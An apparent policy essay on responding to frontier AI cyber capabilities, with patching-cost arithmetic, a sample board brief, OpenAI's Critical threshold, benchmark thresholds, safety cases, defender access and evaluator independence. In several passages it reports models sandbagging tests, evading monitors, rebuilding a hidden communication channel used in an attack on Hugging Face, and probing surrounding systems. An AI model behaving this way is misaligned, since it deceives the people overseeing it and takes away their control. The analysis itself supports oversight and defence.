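Whether to install an urgent update at once or test it first depends partly on how likely a break-in is during testing. Suppose a wholesaler would lose £40,000 for each day its ordering system is down, and £1m from a serious break-in. If an untested update has a 2% chance of stopping orders for a day, installing it immediately costs £800 on average. If three days of testing would remove that risk but leave the flaw unpatched in the meantime, then, leaving aside staff costs, waiting is cheaper only if the chance of a break-in through the flaw during those days is below 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250. The chance is probably higher than that for an internet-facing system with a flaw that attackers already exploit, so the wholesaler should patch it at once. It may well be lower for a machine that an intruder could reach only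 after getting past other defences, so testing first is sensible there.

Fast patching becomes more expensive as the number of updates grows. The NCSC expects a surge in updates, and Expert Insights reports that models used inside the British government are finding flaws that would previously have taken weeks or months to discover. The wholesaler should expect to lose £24,000 a year to failed updates if it installs 30 urgent ones, and £72,000, with nearly two outages, if it installs 90. Taking a system off the internet avoids most of this loss, because its updates can then usually wait for testing.

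Industrial and medical equipment is harder to update. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies acknowledged that operational systems have long update cycles, but still told the owners of these systems to prioritise security updates. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout warned, in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, that in such places "the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack itself". He was talking about automated defences, but a rushed update to the monitors on a hospital ward carries the same danger. Isolating the equipment from the rest of the network is usually a safer first step.

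### Small firms, repeated alarms and vendors

Keeping one person on duty at all times means covering 168 hours a week, which takes about four and a half employees working 37.5 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Many small firms have no IT staff at all. Just Security notes that criminals have for years targeted "cyber poor" businesses, hospitals and schools because these organisations can't afford the best defences or hold out against a ransom demand.

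Kendall and Jarvis offered small firms a free toolkit and free cyber insurance if they obtain Cyber Essentials, and said the certificate is neither expensive nor difficult for most businesses to get. This helps with basic protection but not with responding to attacks at the weekend. For a firm of twenty people, the realistic choices are automatic updates, fewer systems exposed to the internet, and a supplier to look after the rest. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* recommends detecting and responding to stolen credentials within minutes, which a firm of that size could manage only through a supplier or an automatic system.

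Executives can also tire of repeated warnings. British firms received six official ones in under eight months: the ministers' letter in April, the patching advice in May, the Five Eyes statement in June, another statement from the NCSC in August after AI agents under test had acted against real organisations, the NCSC's annual report in November and Haigh's post in December. Pinsent Masons' *Frontier AI cyber risk warnings grow louder as GPT-6 Astra is released* describes further warnings from financial regulators. Press coverage made some of the warnings more alarming. The Five Eyes agencies wrote that AI would transform cyber capabilities within months, and Gizmodo's headline was *Top Intel Agencies Say AI-Driven Cyber Catastrophes Are Imminent*.

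The rise in attacks suggests the warnings were not false alarms, but a director who has heard six of them without an attack on the company may still stop listening. An adviser can help by agreeing with the board in advance which developments would change the company's plans, then passing on a new warning only if it reports one of those developments.

Evidence on whether firms act on such warnings is mostly indirect. Early Warning notified 8,500 organisations of suspected compromises in the year to August, according to ITPro, but that figure doesn't measure how many acted on the notice. In the same article, Sam Thornton of the security company Bridewell, who has worked in the field for over 20 years, finds it "frustrating" that default passwords and exposed systems are still being discussed. Horne blames years of "failure to implement even basic cyber protections". Both men mostly see organisations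 that have problems, so they may underestimate how many others did what the agencies asked. Still, their comments make it hard to believe that one more general warning will be enough.

Security vendors benefit from this advice. In August, IOActive, which sells security testing, published *The Five Eyes AI Shift in Cyber Risk Statement* (2026), a page on what industry leaders "need to know now". IOActive's commercial interest doesn't make the agencies' statement wrong, and most of the measures the agencies recommend need no special product. The agencies wrote that success "will not come from having the most tools", though they also urged firms to use AI in their defences.

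Advisers with no security product to sell can make the opposite mistake. In *That Mythos moment*, the law firm Stephenson Harwood told clients that AISI's April test had "debunked extreme fears", but the test had no defenders, so it couldn't show that they would stop an attack. The firm's practical conclusion was sounder: success against well-defended organisations was unproven, but poorly secured systems were increasingly exposed.

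### A one-page brief

The invented wholesaler sells plumbing parts and has 250 employees. Its four IT staff work weekdays. Suppliers check stock levels over the internet on a server whose maker stopped issuing updates in 2024, and the office and warehouse systems share administrator passwords. The costs below are also invented.

> **For decision by the board, 8 December 2026**
>
> **Finding**
>
> In a UK government test, two AI models took control of the most sensitive part of a simulated company network in all 23 completed attempts, with nobody guiding them. They started with a connection to internal systems, their safeguards were off, and no security team was there to stop them.
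>
> **What this means for us**
>
> That network had stronger internal controls than ours. We should assume that a capable intruder who gets in on a Friday evening could control our systems by Monday. Models of similar ability that anyone can run will probably be available during 2027. We have no sign that anyone is targeting us.
>
> **Limits of the test**
>
> The test did not measure how easily anyone could get into our network, or whether monitoring would stop them.
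>
> **Decisions**
>
> We ask the board to approve three measures.
>
> 1. We would disconnect the old stock server from the internet by 18 December and check it for intruders. This would cost £5,000, plus ten hours a week of staff time to answer suppliers by phone until we replace the server in September 2027.
> 2. From 4 January, IT would have authority to install urgent updates on internet-facing systems within 12 hours, or to disconnect any system it can't update. This would cost £45,000 a year for an outside company to cover nights and weekends, plus about £24,000 a year in lost orders when updates go wrong.
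> 3. We would make sure we can restore ordering within two days of losing every server, and prove it in a full rehearsal by 28 February. This would cost £30,000. We would currently need about ten days.
>
> **What would change this advice**
>
> - If a model that anyone can run passes a comparable test, we will replace the stock server within three months.
> - If models break into a monitored network from outside, we will ask for money for round-the-clock monitoring.
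> - If urgent updates interrupt ordering twice in six months, we will test updates for a day before installing them.
> - If the rehearsal fails, we will fix the backups before spending on any other security.

The first and third decisions would be sensible even if the models had failed. The server is a danger to the firm whoever attacks it, and the firm could lose its servers to a fire as well as to a criminal. Cutting the recovery time from ten days to two would save £320,000 in a serious incident. If the improvement lasts three years, it pays for itself if the chance of such an incident is above about 3% a year.

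The second decision is harder to justify on cost. Reducing the chance of a £1m break-in costs £69,000 a year, so it pays for itself only if it lowers that chance by about seven percentage points a year. A board that doubts it will could switch on automatic updates and do without the outside company. That would save £45,000 a year, but an update that failed on a Friday night might then stop orders until Monday.

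## Advising governments

A company has to plan for whatever AI models exist, but a government can also influence which models developers release and who may use them. An adviser to ministers deals with four separate decisions, and evidence strong enough for one may be too weak for another.

| Decision | Evidence it needs | Cost of being too strict | Cost of being too lax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a developer may release a model | Tests of what the model can do without safeguards, and of how well the safeguards hold | Users and defenders wait for a useful tool | Attackers gain the capability, permanently if the model is open-weight |
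| Who gets full access | What the users would fix, and how well they protect their accounts | Flaws stay open for longer | A criminal gets the unrestricted version through a careless user |
| What developers must disclose | A plausible reason to think the information would change a decision | Paperwork and possible leaks | Officials rely on claims that nobody has checked |
| Where to spend on defence | Which important systems are weak | Less money for other services | Hospitals and utilities stay easy to attack |

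The amount of evidence needed before a release depends on whether anyone can reverse the decision. Suppose three months of extra testing would delay an open-weight model and lose £20m in benefits, while releasing a dangerous model would cause £2bn of harm. The delay is worthwhile if the tests have more than a 1% chance of preventing such a release. If the model is closed and the developer could withdraw it before the harm passed £100m, the chance would have to be above 20%.

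### OpenAI's Critical threshold

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer or government takes agreed precautions. Setting it early makes it harder to relax the precautions once a profitable product is ready. OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI places a model at the Critical cyber level if it meets either of two conditions:

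- **Exploits:** without human intervention, the model can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and write working exploits for them.
- **Whole attacks:** given only a general goal, the model can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets.

OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at this level on 1 September 2026. It cited the ExploitBench results and assessments led by human experts. Astra combined previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to get from an ordinary user's account to full control.

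This evidence fits the first condition better than the second, but one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, and OpenAI didn't say how much the experts helped. Zero Energy later provided some evidence for the second condition, but Astra started inside that network, so the attack was not complete.

A "Critical" classification requires stronger safeguards but does not bar the company from selling the model, though a minister may assume from the word that it does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that these safeguards apply even while only the company's own staff are using the model. OpenAI released Astra two days after classifying it, having judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough.

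### Does Irregular's finding conflict with the classification?

Irregular found that Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened" targets. This probably doesn't contradict OpenAI's account, because the two organisations tested different targets, and OpenAI's "hardened" probably doesn't mean the same as "fully hardened". If Astra did escape the sandbox of a hardened browser, its failures against other targets don't change that.

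In Irregular's tests, Astra failed most of the FrontierCyber challenges, including every Elite one. This is evidence against a broad reading of "many hardened systems", so the Critical classification is better supported as a precaution than as a description of what Astra can do.

A precautionary rating is enough for a release decision. If OpenAI rated Astra too high, some defenders face unnecessary refusals, but a rating that was too low might have led the company to release the model with weaker safeguards. Irregular also concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems". A public warning needs firmer evidence, and a government shouldn't cite the rating as proof that AI can break into any well-protected network.

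### Thresholds tied to a score

A threshold tied to a benchmark score leaves a developer much less room for judgement than having to decide whether a model can attack "many hardened systems". Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, proposes two such benchmark thresholds for cyberattacks in its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It sorts models into a green zone for routine use, a yellow zone that calls for stronger precautions, and a red zone in which the developer should suspend development or release.

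A model enters the yellow zone if it solves at least 17 of the 40 capture-the-flag tasks in Cybench or earns more than 50% of the available points on PACEbench. PACEbench tests attacks on real software flaws, some of them on networks of several machines or behind firewalls. These thresholds correspond to safety scores below 0.6 on Cybench and below 0.5 on PACEbench, where the safety score is 1 minus the model's benchmark score. In July 2025 the best model on Cybench, DeepSeek-R1, solved 10 tasks. The best model on PACEbench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 41.7%.

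The main advantage of such a rule is that anyone with the results can tell whether a model has crossed the line, and a developer can't reinterpret the line after an awkward result. But the developer could still influence the result through the way the test is set up. Shanghai AI Lab limited each Cybench attempt to 30 messages, and a model that stays below the line under that limit might cross it if allowed 300.

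The laboratory treats these thresholds only as early warnings. It says assessing the red line of real-world destruction through cyberattacks requires more realistic tests and the judgement of security professionals.

**Saturation.** In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved each of the 35 Cybench tasks it was given in all ten attempts. Even if the model had failed the five tasks Anthropic did not run, its safety score would have been about 0.13. The rule would have correctly called for precautions, but it could not have shown that a later model was more dangerous. Anthropic concluded that Cybench is no longer informative enough about the most advanced models.

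*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically alike and close to the highest achievable score. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. Saturation can hide differences between models that matter to a government. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, many early comparisons of GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview used nearly saturated benchmarks, although the released version of Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

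Cybench's tasks come from past capture-the-flag hacking competitions. If a model saw the solutions during training, its score could overstate its ability and cause a false alarm. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) warns that published capture-the-flag scores may partly reflect memorised answers.

An artificially low score is more dangerous. A developer that wanted to avoid restrictions could train its model to fail the tasks named in the rule. A model might also hide its ability. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught.

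**Replacing the benchmark.** A new version of a benchmark needs a new threshold. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) enlarged PACEbench from 15 test environments to 32 and changed the weights in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, an updated edition of the Shanghai report. The top score fell from 41.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 33.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though the latter is a newer model. With the old weights, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have scored 38% on the new tasks.

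The new edition also contradicts itself. According to the text, no model beat any of the three firewalls, but in the table, three models, including Sonnet 4.5, beat one. If the text is right, Sonnet 4.5 scored only 27%. A government that had written "50% on PACEbench" into law would have to decide which version it meant and check the arithmetic.

A benchmark score is more useful for triggering a fuller assessment than for deciding whether to release an AI system. A rule that uses a score should specify the benchmark version and the token budget, require that some of the tasks be kept secret, and set a date for replacing them.

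### Safety cases

That fuller assessment could be a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The nuclear, rail and aviation industries already use safety cases. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for offensive cyber capability. The template breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each one directly. An argument explains why each set of narrower claims is enough to support the broader one. The template also lists "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence.

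The developer's overall claim is that the model lacks the ability to create unacceptable cyber risk, even without safeguards.

| Step | Example of a claim | Evidence | Where the argument can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the risk | Familiar attacks pose no unacceptable risk, and the developer would catch new kinds in time | Tests for familiar attacks, monitoring and an emergency plan for new ones | Harm may come too fast, and the developer has strong reasons not to withdraw a product |
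| Choose scenarios | The model can't make a technical non-expert as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice at attacking critical infrastructure | Earlier research and expert advice | Governments may keep some attack methods secret |
| Choose tasks | A model that fails two sets of capture-the-flag tasks would be little help in that scenario | Trials showing how people of each skill level score | Evaluators may choose tasks that the model does badly |
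| Run the tests | The model scored below the apprentice level, and testers got its best performance | Scores, transcripts and independent review | Testers may try too little, or the model may hide its ability |

Goemans and colleagues advise developers to start with the easiest scenarios, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This isn't always a safe assumption, since tasks that are hard for people may not be hard for models, and vice versa. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, succeeded on a slightly larger share of Irregular's Hard challenges than of its Easy ones.

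Doubts about each step also add up. If officials are 90% confident in each of the four steps, and errors in the steps are independent, they should be only about 66% confident that all four hold. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false, but suggest attaching probabilities in later versions.

OpenAI can't use this template for Astra, because it has already said that the model is highly capable. It has to argue instead that safeguards would prevent misuse and that the model would not cause harm on its own. OpenAI has published evidence for both claims. In its tests of attempts to bypass refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation inspired by the Hugging Face incident, Astra never tried to break into the surrounding systems, while Sol tried in 56% of tests.

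Both claims have weak points. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once, though they would still face other filters and account monitoring. OpenAI also updated the system card on 9 September to warn that observing no failures does not establish reliability, after finding that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

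A regulator who receives a safety case can ask for better evidence on the weakest claim instead of accepting or rejecting the whole argument. For Astra, that might mean asking an outside team to attack the monitoring system.

### Earlier access for defenders

Defenders can prepare better in the months before open-weight models match Astra if they can use a strong closed model. Developers already give some users early access. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to vetted partners, giving priority to companies and open-source developers who would use it to secure their own systems. Its filters monitored these partners' requests but did not block them. For strong models on general release, Anthropic planned to block clearly prohibited uses and most requests for exploit development. It later released one model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

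There is some evidence that AI helps defenders. Carter Musheno's article for CSIS reports that AI systems in a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. Musheno concludes that policy should ensure defenders can use such models before attackers do.

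One objection is that criminals may steal a defender's access. If 20 organisations have full access and each has a 1% chance a year of losing its login to a criminal, the chance that at least one does is about 18%. With 100 organisations, it is 63%. The developer can close a stolen account, but a fast agent may already have done damage.

Finding flaws can also create risk if nobody has time to fix them. An intruder who obtained an organisation's list of 400 unpatched flaws could use it to plan an attack. And if developers choose who gets access to the AI systems, they can favour their best customers, while a small hospital without security staff gains nothing directly.

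These objections justify choosing the first users carefully, but not delaying access for everyone. The best candidates maintain widely used software, because one repair protects everyone who installs it, including the small hospital. A government could ask them to show that they can fix flaws quickly and protect their accounts, then widen access if the first months go well.

### Spending on defence

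Restricting a model delays attackers at best, so governments also need to prepare for attacks that get through. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, offers a framework for deciding how to do this, made up of questions about possible action in seven areas: work with private companies, diplomacy, law enforcement, finance, commerce, the military and intelligence.

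This range is useful because a technology minister may think only of rules for AI developers. New rules for closed models won't stop a gang that is using an open-weight model, but police may still be able to arrest its members, and finance officials may be able to block its ransom payments.

Hodgson and colleagues recommend that governments continue to rehearse AI-enabled attacks in war games, expand their AI expertise and access, make critical infrastructure more resilient, and use AI responsibly in their own defences. They wrote before any model had completed AISI's ranges, and none of their advice depends on the Zero Energy result. Resilience should usually come first, because a hospital that can keep working without its computers is safer whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent. War games cost less, and may reveal that nobody knows who can order a hospital network offline outside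 working hours.

### What developers should disclose

A test score alone doesn't tell a government who has become more dangerous. CSIS's list of what an evaluation should measure covers six things:

- the harmful outcome, and the point at which it becomes feasible
- the actor, and the resources that actor already has
- the obstacle that the model removes or weakens
- the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or the expertise required
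- the human work and physical constraints that remain
- whether the same capability also helps defenders

AISI's account of Zero Energy covers the outcome and many of the remaining constraints. It doesn't cover how much AI would change what a particular attacker could do, because AISI didn't measure uplift. The CSIS list omits the number of attempts, the token budget and the scoring method, which a disclosure rule should also require.

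Evaluators have to publish enough for others to check their work without publishing a guide for attackers. Irregular rightly left out the technical details of the flaws Astra found, because some may still exist in systems people use. But secrecy can also hide weak evidence. Neither Irregular nor OpenAI listed the controls that made its targets "hardened", although such a list would help readers judge the results and give attackers little they could use.

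A sensible rule would give different information to different people. The public would get the number of attempts, the test conditions, the controls on the targets and the known problems. The makers of the affected software would learn about flaws at once, and the public after a patch was available. Security agencies and approved evaluators would see the exploits and full transcripts in confidence. Test tasks would stay secret so that developers could not train models on them.

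### Who checks the developers

If only a few approved people can see the full evidence, their independence matters a great deal. Developers test their own products and often choose the outsiders who check them. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would work with relevant government agencies and "select AI safety organizations" to test Astra. Irregular says it "worked with OpenAI" on its evaluation and praises the company's commitment to testing, but doesn't say who paid. A contractor that relies on developers for income has a reason not to upset them, even if nobody asks it to change a result.

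A developer may want its model to score high or low on hacking tests, so readers can't correct for its bias by assuming it prefers a low score. A high score may delay a release, but it also advertises a powerful model to security companies. A developer may therefore be pleased with a report that its model is dangerous, as long as the report also praises its safeguards.

Public institutes such as AISI depend on developers for access to models, though not for funding. If access is voluntary, a developer that dislikes one report can withhold the next model or provide it too late for thorough testing. Voluntary access can also give the developer control over what is published, as when METR's agreement with OpenAI gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's post before publication.

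Outside testing can also miss problems that occur inside a company. Musheno's article for CSIS cites a timeline in which OpenAI's models coordinated exploits during training, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI noticed after an outage, fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days, the agents recreated their communication channel, which they later used in the attack. A regulator with a right to be told about the first episode might have asked for a longer pause.

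Some governments have legal powers that don't depend on a developer's consent. Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model to investigate systemic risks, or to check that the developer is following the law when the developer's own information is not enough. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 lets it ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission can use these powers effectively only if it has skilled staff and adequate test ranges.

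A government without such a law can set requirements through its purchasing. CSIS recommends requiring developers that sell advanced models to American agencies to accept repeated evaluations, report incidents, keep audit logs and have their models reassessed after material changes. Musheno also wants Congress to fund secure cyber ranges, access for independent evaluators and permanent government expertise. Public funding would make evaluators less dependent on the companies they assess. However, purchasing rules do not bind a developer that gives its model away and seeks no government business.
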